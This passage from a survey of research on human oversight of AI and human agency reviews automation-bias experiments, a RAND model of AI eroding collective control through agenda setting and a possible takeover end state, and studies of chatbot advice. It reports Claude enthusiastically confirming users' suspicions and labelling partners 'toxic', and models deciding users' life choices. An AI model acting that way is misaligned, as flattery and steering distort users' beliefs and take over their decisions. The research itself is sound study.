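Results varied widely around the average. Adding the AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to make results worse when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but the combination was right only 69% of the time. People who know a subject well seem better at judging when to trust the machine.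 Combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than on choosing between given options, although far fewer experiments covered creative tasks.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI was weaker than today's. Stronger AI probably makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on the machine, for the reason shown in the table. But the standard the three researchers used is also demanding. An office often does not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better at a task, and may find out only by running both for a while.

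### Experiments on overrides

Later experiments have examined what makes people accept a wrong recommendation. Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% in the group whose advice had no errors. Although they were trained and free to ignore the advice, they did not reliably filter out its mistakes. The study does not show whether they would have done better alone, because it had no group working without advice.

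In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter (2025) had 2,784 people check a machine's suggestions. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. This suggests that requiring employment service staff to complete a form after every override may discourage them from correcting the system's mistakes. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it.

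Reviewers are also a weak defence against discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI. The participants followed discriminatory recommendations as often as fair ones. This is not surprising, because a reviewer sees one applicant at a time. Discrimination may be visible only across hundreds of applicants, so an office would do better to look for it in the statistics.

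In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This held in all three of their experiments, one of which involved 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants may have been unusually alert, because their experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly through its use of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

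Machines do not always make better decisions than people. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in a Wisconsin county, where a judge saw a risk score before some bail decisions but not others. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following the score alone would have produced worse ones. Removing the judge because of the average result in the meta-analysis would have been a mistake there.

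### When review helps

Review is most useful when the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up records themselves, an advantage that officials don't have when they see only the figures the software uses.

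She also needs enough time to consider each case and an employer who does not make it harder or riskier to disagree with the system than to agree. Since nobody can study every file closely, an office might have her review the decisions that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as stopping someone's income, and let routine approvals through. She should later learn how her cases turned out, because otherwise she cannot tell her good overrides from her bad ones. The office has to count the correct decisions she wrongly overrides as well as the mistakes she corrects. Meeting these conditions costs money, so a system with effective review is unlikely to save as much as governments hope when they buy it.

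A defender of human review can reply that all these tests measure the wrong thing, because review also gives people a hearing. A jobseeker who has looked after her father for three years may want somebody to listen to her before the office decides what help she gets, even if the decision stays the same. The AMS's procedure offered her some of this. She would have had an interview, and the caseworker would have had to record any objection she made to the caseworker's assessment. Error rates do not measure the value of such a conversation, and dignity-based arguments for human decisions never depended on people being more accurate than machines.

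This is a good reason to give people a hearing, but a weaker one for having an official check every score, because an official can approve a thousand scores without speaking to anyone. A caseworker can also listen to a jobseeker without first looking at a prediction about her. But the caseworker must be able to act on what she hears. If the jobseeker explains that her father has since moved into a nursing home, the caseworker must be able to change the entry for care duties and offer her the course.

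## Doubts that people control the technology they use, since 2020

A caseworker who corrects an entry for care duties controls one file, but laws on human oversight assume that the people who make, buy and regulate software can steer its effects on society. Edward Lee, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the Vienna Manifesto, thinks they mostly cannot. He set out his doubts in a 2020 book, *The Coevolution*, and digital humanists have argued about them since.

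### Technology as evolution

In a short essay, *Are We Losing Control?* (2022), Lee criticises what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that somebody deliberately decided on every feature of a technology. He held this belief for most of his forty years as an engineer, but now compares it to carrying groceries home from the supermarket and regarding them as one's own achievement.

Evolution needs variation, selection and copying, and Lee finds all three in software. Engineers supply the variation, but an engineer who writes a new feature uses programming languages, libraries and search engines that others made, and Lee thinks these affect the result more than all her deliberate decisions. Users and their culture do the selecting. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who argued that the sea shapes the fishing boats of Brittany, because boatbuilders copy existing boats and a very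 bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. He calls the process coevolution because Facebook also changes the teenagers.

In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) finds it absurd to say that all of humanity controls anything. He compares anyone else who tries to steer technology to a driver on roads that shift with every turn she takes. His main evidence is privacy law. Legislators tried to change how companies behave, but users got small print and pop-ups that made them accept the terms or leave. He expects little more from bans on particular technologies, and thinks that breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up technology's mutations. Even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, he argues, that would give little assurance against bad outcomes. He thinks people can still nudge technology's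 development through incentives, penalties and public education.

The same reasoning could undermine the Manifesto's rule that people should make the decisions that affect rights. Lee's example is Pokémon GO, a phone game in which players walk around catching imaginary creatures. Businesses paid the game's maker to place creatures nearby to attract customers. If software can steer people this easily, he argues, putting a person in charge of an autonomous weapon may add little human control, because the software can steer that person too. Tests of human review support a milder version of this claim, because reviewers accept many wrong recommendations but do better when they have information of their own.

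A software company's managers can select designs on purpose, whereas the sea selects boats without intent. They can buy a competitor, choose the default settings, and test two versions of a page on a million users to see which one keeps them on it longer. Lee's theory explains well why nobody foresaw what Facebook would become. He is also right that users share the blame for it, but their share is much smaller than the company's, since a girl who joined because her friends had joined could change almost nothing about the design.

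### Partial control

Prem replies that people who lack full control may still have some. Lee himself compares technology to the natural environment, which people have shaped through farming and breeding without fully controlling it. A dog breeder cannot design an animal gene by gene, but she can shape a breed over generations by choosing which dogs have puppies. Prem also warns that technology companies like to describe their products as the next necessary step. Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, calls this a rhetoric of inevitability and argues that it distracts the public from what the companies intend.

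Since Lee believes in nudging and Prem admits that control is partial, they differ mainly over how strongly people can influence technology. Lee's view that bans do not work is too general. Governments banned leaded petrol in one country after another, and refineries and carmakers adapted. Austria's jobseeker score never went into compulsory use after the data protection authority objected to it. But a fuel additive or one agency's software is easier to stop than the collection of personal data, on which thousands of companies depend, so Lee may be right about privacy law.

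### Nowotny's paradox of prediction

Helga Nowotny describes a way of losing control that does not depend on any theory of evolution. In The Montreal Review's *In AI we trust*, which presents her 2021 book of that name, she says that people use AI to gain control over the future, while its power to make them act as it predicts reduces their agency over that future. A letting website with 500 flats shows how this can happen:

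1. A woman wants to find a flat without reading 500 advertisements, and the website's owner wants to know what she will rent. Both are trying to make the future less uncertain.
2. The software predicts her choice from her clicks and those of similar users, and shows her the 10 flats with the highest scores.
3. She rents one of the 10. She never saw the other 490, so she could hardly have chosen one of them.
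4. The software counts her choice as a correct prediction and relies more heavily on the same pattern for its next list.

Suppose 40 of the 500 flats would have suited her and the list includes 6 of them. Most people would gladly give up the other 34 to save several evenings of reading. She loses more if those 34 differ in kind from the 6, for instance because they are all in a district she has never considered.

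The fourth step can also make a chance pattern persist. Suppose she likes the north and the south of the city equally, but her first ten clicks happen to be on six northern flats and four southern ones. If the next list has the same proportions, she will probably keep clicking in about that ratio, and the records will seem to confirm a preference she never had. If the software fills the list only from the district with more clicks, the southern flats disappear, and she can no longer correct the mistake by clicking on them.

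If 90% of the owner's customers rent a flat from their first list, the forecast may have been good or it may have left them no alternative. To find out which, he would have to show some customers a list drawn up in another way and see whether they rented from it just as often and were just as satisfied.

Forecasts can also come true because people's view of the algorithm changes what they do. Nowotny compares such forecasts to self-fulfilling prophecies in *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*. A "96% match" label might persuade the woman to take a flat she would otherwise have rejected. Nowotny thinks that people lose agency in this way when they forget that humans created the technology. Remembering this may help the woman distrust the label, but she still won't see the 490 missing flats.

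Some forecasts have the opposite effect. Drivers who hear of a traffic jam take another road, and a patient who learns that she has a high risk of diabetes can change her diet. Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni, writing about algorithmic forecasts in medicine, ask whether a predicted future can still be open. They say the effect of forecasts on behaviour is an old problem for probabilistic prediction, and suggest that newer methods seem to turn it into a resource. The patient gains agency because she can see her forecast and act against it, while the woman looking for a flat sees only the result of hers.

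Lee's question about who "we" are also applies to Nowotny, who writes as if the same people gained control and lost it. On the website, the owner gains influence over what his customers do, while the customers save time but give up some of their choice. Control passes from the customers to the owner, which is not paradoxical.

### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research institute RAND, propose a way to measure such transfers when groups make decisions. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into a decision. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if the group adopts whatever the coalition's members agree on. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

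Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They identify three ways people can lose collective agency. An organisation can remove people from a decision, let AI systems join those who decide, or let AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. They call the third way "agenda control".

An invented housing committee, which allocates flats by simple majority, shows what the measures pick up:

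| Who decides | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, after two have left | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people and two AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five people and six AI systems | 6 | 462 | 0 |
| Five people, choosing from a list that an AI system drew up | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Two AI systems that join and vote alike need only two people on their side to win, whereas people who oppose them need four of the five. Six AI systems can decide everything among themselves. The numbers in the last row are the same as in the first, even if the software has left the neediest family off the list, so anyone who counts coalitions also has to find out who chose the options. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people do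 not know about the options they have lost.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This also describes a jury that must be unanimous, since its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. The end state is alarming only if the coalition includes few or no people, so the measure of membership matters more than the other two measures.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave that state. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing software from many institutions would be costly and complicated. All three are plausible, but a theorem about coalitions cannot establish claims about behaviour, skills and costs. The end state is a result within the model, not a forecast.

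He suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. However, fewer overrides may just mean that the recommendations have improved. Moon and Boudreaux want governments to consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as military applications, and to check whether organisations could still return decisions to humans. A committee member who follows every AI recommendation would satisfy this minimum, as well as the Manifesto's rule.

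The model is a more exact version of a worry that other researchers have about whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people can lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because voting and consumer choice become weaker means of control as AI replaces human labour and thought. But social choice theory can also help people gain control. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a rule that turns people's conflicting preferences into one result, so that developers can judge the system by the criteria that theorists apply to voting rules. The paper finds collective decisions at many stages of a system's development, which supports Prem's view that there are places to intervene. It describes its framework as a first step.

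### Winning a vote without voting

Political scientists studied agenda control long before anyone worried about software. Suppose three members of the housing committee have one flat to give, and a family, a pensioner and a student have applied. They rank the applicants as follows:

- Ada: family, pensioner, student
- Ben: pensioner, student, family
- Cem: student, family, pensioner

Two of the three committee members prefer the family to the pensioner, two prefer the pensioner to the student, and two prefer the student to the family. If the committee first votes between the family and the pensioner, the family wins but then loses the flat to the student. If it starts with the pensioner and the student, the family gets the flat. If it starts with the student and the family, the pensioner gets it. Whoever sets the order can choose the winner without voting, lying or hiding an applicant.

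Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, note that a theorem by Richard McKelvey applies to votes on policies that can be represented as points in a space. It implies that whoever controls the agenda can almost always get any outcome she wants. Scholars used to think that voters could limit this power by looking ahead and voting tactically. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that this is often not enough. In their model, the agenda setter has no vote but makes proposals as the voting proceeds. When there are enough possible policies, she gets her favourite outcome even if voters know everyone's preferences.

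The theorems assume an agenda setter who wants a particular outcome. That assumption holds reasonably well for a program that ranks flats by the commission they earn, since the company is the real agenda setter. It does not hold for a program that merely summarises applications badly, because its omissions are errors. Letting members add applicants to the list is a simple protection against both problems, but it works only if someone knows whom the program left out.

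### Losing agency to an obedient system

A company that ranks flats by commission serves its own interests, but Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people can also lose agency to a system that tries only to do what they want. Many AI safety researchers aim to build such a system, which they call intent-aligned.

Mitelut and colleagues begin with the premise that people's intentions are not fixed, since advice and surroundings help to form them. A system can therefore gain a person's approval either by serving their intentions or by changing them. The letting website can find the woman better flats, or it can get her used to the ones it has. Both raise her satisfaction, and the second may be easier. She might not notice, because people can feel in control when they are not. Mitelut and colleagues cite psychological research in which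 people believed they had caused events that had other causes.

They define agency by the goals that are open to a person. Each goal *g* has a value *f*(*g*), which depends on how much it would contribute to her well-being and whether she is able to achieve it. Her agency at time *t* is the sum:

*F*ₜ = Σ *f*(*g*ᵢ,ₜ)

A large gain in one goal could hide the loss of another, so the calculation multiplies the new value of every goal that has become less valuable by a factor ζ and leaves the other values unchanged.

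This penalty doesn't work as intended. Suppose the woman could live near her work, have a garden or live near her sister, and these goals are worth 10, 6 and 4, for a total of 20. The website's suggestions raise the first to 15, leave the second at 6 and reduce the third to 1. The plain sum rises to 22. Even if ζ is 0, so that the third goal no longer counts, the total is 21, and the change still looks like an improvement. A negative ζ would punish a partial loss but not a complete one, because a goal worth 0 is still worth 0 when multiplied by ζ. Subtracting a penalty for the value lost would solve the problem. If the penalty were twice the loss, for example, losing the third goal entirely would give 21 − 8 = 13.

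In their simulations, Mitelut and colleagues treat agency as keeping one's options over time. They argue that simulated people lose options under only two conditions: some choices bring greater rewards than others, and recommendations affect how much people value each choice. In one result, the AI system drastically changed simulated people's goals even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Since the simulation has this feedback built in, it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how strong it is on a real website.

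Counting options also has a drawback as a measure of agency, because the sum *F* is the same whether a person chose to give up options or lost them without noticing. A woman who marries or trains as a surgeon closes off many other lives, but she exercises agency in doing so because she chose to give them up.

A digital humanist would object more to the proposed remedy than to the mathematics. Because people judge effects on their own agency poorly, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to make more of these judgements. They admit that the calculation would be very demanding, and suggest checking recommendations against basic human rights as a practical first step. In a footnote, they even consider it feasible that people would be better off if safe systems chose their goals for them. That would end what Nida-Rümelin calls human authorship, even if people lived well.

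### People and their tools

If technology helps form people's intentions, it may be a mistake to treat people as separate from their tools. Pezzano (2024), in *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?*, examines the ideas of the human being that underlie the Vienna Manifesto and the earlier Onlife Manifesto, which a group of scholars wrote for the European Commission. He calls digital humanism "extroverted" when its main aim is to make technology more human. In his subtitle, he calls for an "introverted" kind, which would focus on the people whom technology forms.

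In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory and so part of his mind. On this view, people never had an agency independent of tools that technology could reduce.

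Prem's article appeared about six weeks before Pezzano's, but it contains much of a reply to Pezzano's criticism. Prem points out that the Vienna Manifesto itself describes people and technology as evolving together. He counts digital humanism among the critical successors of the older humanism, and would rather study people's relations with machines than list features that only people have. The criticism therefore applies better to the slogan that machines are not people than to Prem's version of digital humanism.

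Digital humanists can accept what Clark and Chalmers say about Otto and still ask who else can write in his notebook. If another museum paid to have the address changed, Otto would go to the wrong place and believe he had remembered the right address. The more closely a tool is part of a person's thinking, the more it matters to her who controls it.

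## Handing thinking to chatbots, since 2022

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, composes new text on request, so people can ask it for an argument, an apology or an opinion of their marriage. Otto's notebook could only give back what somebody had written in it. The Vienna Manifesto predates ChatGPT by three years. In *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, Prem still finds the manifesto's diagnosis largely valid, but adds that generative AI has changed whom people ask for advice and how they see themselves.

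### Nowotny on writing, printing and chatbots

In 2024 Helga Nowotny compared chatbots with earlier technologies that moved mental work out of people's heads. Writing let people store knowledge outside their memories, and Plato complained that it would make them remember less. It also gave power to the few priests and rulers who controlled the texts. Printing brought books to many more readers, who could compare and correct them. People now use chatbots to produce knowledge, which goes beyond storing and spreading it.

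The comparison is partly reassuring, since few people today regret that they can't recite an epic from memory. But Nowotny argues that attitudes to learning and the distribution of power also had to change for print to bring its benefits. Unlike a book, a chatbot can apologise and explain that it was programmed that way, and she thinks this gets users into the habit of treating it as if it were like them. She compares this to the societies described by the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, where people could not repair a canoe or plant a garden without invoking gods and spirits. People can treat a machine this way without being deceived, as ELIZA's users had shown. Nowotny considers the large companies behind the machines to be the real agents.

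She concludes that people should use these systems as tools, "with humans as last resort", and should always be able to turn to a person. The rule is clear in a benefits office, where an applicant can ask for a caseworker. It is less clear when a woman asks a chatbot at midnight whether to leave her husband, because she has only her own judgment to fall back on. That judgment protects her only if she can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

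### School mathematics

Schools are a good place to test whether chatbots weaken that ability, because an exam shows what students can do without a chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, covering about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. The students were in Turkey and practised under one of three conditions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Some used GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, while others used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and other traditional resources. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

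During practice, GPT Base improved students' performance by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. At those rates, a student who solves 3 problems out of 10 without AI would solve about 4.4 with GPT Base and 6.8 with GPT Tutor. But when the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had a chatbot, equivalent to scoring about 50 points instead of 60.

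GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss. Students who used it did far better in practice but not comparably better in the exam, so a teacher who judged either chatbot by homework would have greatly overestimated how much it helped students learn. Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch". The students had become dependent on it because they had not learned to do the task themselves.

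Chatbots can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants on four areas of mathematics. Those who received hints generated by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. They did slightly better than people with hints from human tutors, but the difference could have been due to chance. Importantly, these learners received hints, whereas students with GPT Base could ask for the solution.

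Both experiments used models that are now old. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between model versions, perhaps because coursework rarely needed the abilities of the newer ones. This suggests the results may go out of date more slowly than the models. But a chatbot that almost never makes a mistake is more tempting to rely on, and comparisons between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 cannot show how students will use one.

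*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Other things changed in those ten years, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the Turkish experiment, but it suggests that the same thing happens outside experiments.

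### Essays and cognitive debt

A better-known study offers weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE*, ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written, and some effects lingered when they later wrote without help.

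Kosmyna's team called this "cognitive debt". The term borrows from software engineering, where debt is the extra work a team creates for itself later by shipping immature code to save time. The metaphor implies later harm, but less brain activity during a task does not show that harm will follow. A person multiplying with a calculator presumably also thinks less about multiplication at that moment.

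The claim of a lasting effect therefore depends on the final session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Only 18 of the 54 participants were left by then (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026), and some of them were switching in the opposite direction, from writing unaided to using ChatGPT. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulate the team but argue for a more conservative interpretation. One such interpretation would be that people who let ChatGPT write an essay pay less attention to that essay, without becoming worse at writing.

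*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a paper on students' habits, describes how a lasting effect could arise. Students who repeatedly hand over their thinking get less practice, so they find it harder to work alone and turn to AI more often. The paper presents this full cycle as a possibility, and to confirm it, researchers would have to follow the same students for years and test them without AI. More senior students and more experienced users were not automatically more responsible in their use of AI, so universities may be wrong to expect students to grow out of the problem.

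### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's judgement as one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately gives a limited task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator. Surrender also differs from copying an answer, which a student may do knowing that she hasn't understood it.

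The researchers adapted a psychological test. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of ten cents, but the right answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. To get this right, people have to question the answer that first comes to mind.

Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered such questions in 9,593 trials. Those with access to a chatbot were free to ignore it but consulted it on more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with answering without the chatbot, people's accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were paid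 for correct answers and told after each question how they had done. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time.

These figures also contain an argument for following the chatbot. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, access to it changes average accuracy by

25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15

percentage points. This is positive whenever *a* is above 0.375. If people reacted as they did in the experiment, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would raise their average accuracy by five points. Someone who wants only correct answers can therefore have a good reason to surrender, at least on puzzles like these.

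A person who relies on a chatbot may lose some agency because she may no longer have reasons of her own for an answer. She may not notice this, since using the chatbot made participants more confident, even after errors. However, participants' accuracy does not show how much they thought. Some may have read a wrong explanation carefully and been persuaded by it, rather than accepting it without scrutiny. Participants who trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less followed it more readily, which fits Shaw and Nave's interpretation but does not prove it.

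Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition, or System 1, from slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave add a "System 3" for artificial cognition outside the brain and call it a functional cognitive agent. Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that Shaw and Nave consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. Their experiments cannot support so broad a claim, because they only tested people solving puzzles with a chatbot on the screen. The name also encourages people to credit the machine with agency, a habit Nowotny warns against. In the 1990s, Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from a simple flight aid, and researchers could explain this without a third system of the mind.

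### Advice in private life

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of control over personal matters, such as quarrels with a partner, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Unlike puzzles, such matters usually have no correct answer. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize common patterns.

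They call a person disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really hers, or acts against her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs first. Or she might let it write a public comment that doesn't express her view. Losing a skill is not in itself disempowering on this definition, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with a satellite receiver.

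A conversation rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

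Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate may therefore be low mainly because many programmers use Claude, rather than because it advises people safely on their marriages.

Users presented a suspicion, Claude enthusiastically agreed, and the users built on its agreement. This happened more often than Claude inventing a falsehood and imposing it on a reluctant user, which was rare. Some users treated technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against them. Others asked who was right in a quarrel and accepted a verdict that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some asked for complete messages to a lover, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who sent such messages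 regretted it and wrote "it wasn't me", which closely fits Nida-Rümelin's idea of losing authorship.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They were less satisfied where there were signs that they had acted against their values, but those who had adopted distorted beliefs still gave more approval than average. A company that trained a chatbot only to please its users could therefore make the problem worse. But in a test of the model of human preferences that Anthropic uses to help train Claude, selecting the answers this model scored highest for 360 invented prompts did little to increase or reduce disempowering answers.

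Potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing their problems. Better models may also have given people fewer simple failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated conversations.

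The rates are rough estimates. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, and the figure includes cases where Claude chose "moderate" and the human chose "mild". Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to false positives. If the classifier wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 50 false cases per 100,000, compared with 76 reported. The study may also have missed cases, because the researchers could not see regrets that users shared only with other people. The researchers had an incentive to play the problem down because Anthropic sells Claude, but they published an unflattering result and the prompts that others would need to repeat the analysis.

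### How chatbots respond to requests for decisions

Sharma and colleagues started from what users and Claude had written to each other. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, instead gave 25 models the same invented requests and graded the replies. They tested six kinds of behaviour with 500 requests each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the requests, and another OpenAI model, o3, deducted points from each reply for specified faults. The averages were as follows:

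| Behaviour | What a high score requires | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values instead of steering her towards conventional benefits such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in a text that the user has entered | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user, even when she asks the model to make it | 39.2% |
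| Encourage learning | Helping a student towards an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner, friend or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for essential missing information | 24.2% |

In one test, a student wanted to understand a problem in her statistics class and asked for guidance without a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her questions, suggested a small experiment and received full marks. Claude 3 Haiku explained the solution and received none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reply resembles those of GPT Tutor, so the Turkish experiment gives some reason to think this part of the benchmark measures something useful.

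When users asked it to make a major decision, the typical model expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Newer models were not consistently better. Several recent ones asked far more clarifying questions than their predecessors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries and the later Claude 4 Sonnet only 12.7%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use today.

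The test of values also shows how hard agency is to grade. It uses odd preferences, such as a strong liking for palindromes, to avoid political disputes. For example, a user might want to turn down a well-paid job because the employer's name doesn't read the same backwards. A good friend would probably ask whether she was sure, but a chatbot would lose points for pushing her towards the job. When 468 people graded a sample of replies, they often disagreed, and o3's grades matched their average better than individual people's grades did. o3 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average rater, but this doesn't make it an authority on agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn companies against treating the scores as a target or a ranking. The benchmark measures replies to a single message and doesn't show how receiving such replies every day affects people.

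### Perceived gains in agency

Many daily users say that chatbots have given them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on video diaries and interviews of about two hours with 51 participants, and focused on people who used chatbots every day. Researchers visited people at home and at work in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the work and employs several of its authors.

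Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their lives. A father in Singapore who had known nothing about support for his autistic son felt he could now question the specialists. Charmaine, also from Singapore, believed she had gained more respect and higher pay because chatbots had helped her write better emails and prepare for meetings. People kept using chatbots despite errors. One business owner was left without a promised presentation ten hours before a meeting with investors, but she kept using the chatbot because she thought it had helped her leave a religious cult.

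Most of these people were sceptical about what AI would do to society, and one was afraid of "getting dumb" after he felt the urge to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. They seldom felt that their greater personal power gave them any influence over employers, governments or the technology itself.

People can feel capable without being so. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident even when the chatbot misled them, and Claude's users liked many of the conversations that distorted their beliefs. But the feeling is still some evidence of agency, because a person who believes she can question a doctor is more likely to do it, and doing it is a real exercise of agency. Some reported gains are also easy to check, such as whether Charmaine's pay rose, although only a comparison with similar colleagues could show whether chatbots were the reason.

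Decisions about relationships are harder to judge. Beacock and colleagues describe Angela, an American who credited her chatbot with helping her leave her partner. In Sharma's data, some users ended relationships because Claude had passed moral judgement on their partners. The two may look the same from outside. A rating given at the end of a chat does not measure what matters, which is whether the person understood her situation correctly, whether the reasons were her own, and whether she would still stand by them after talking to somebody who knew both partners.

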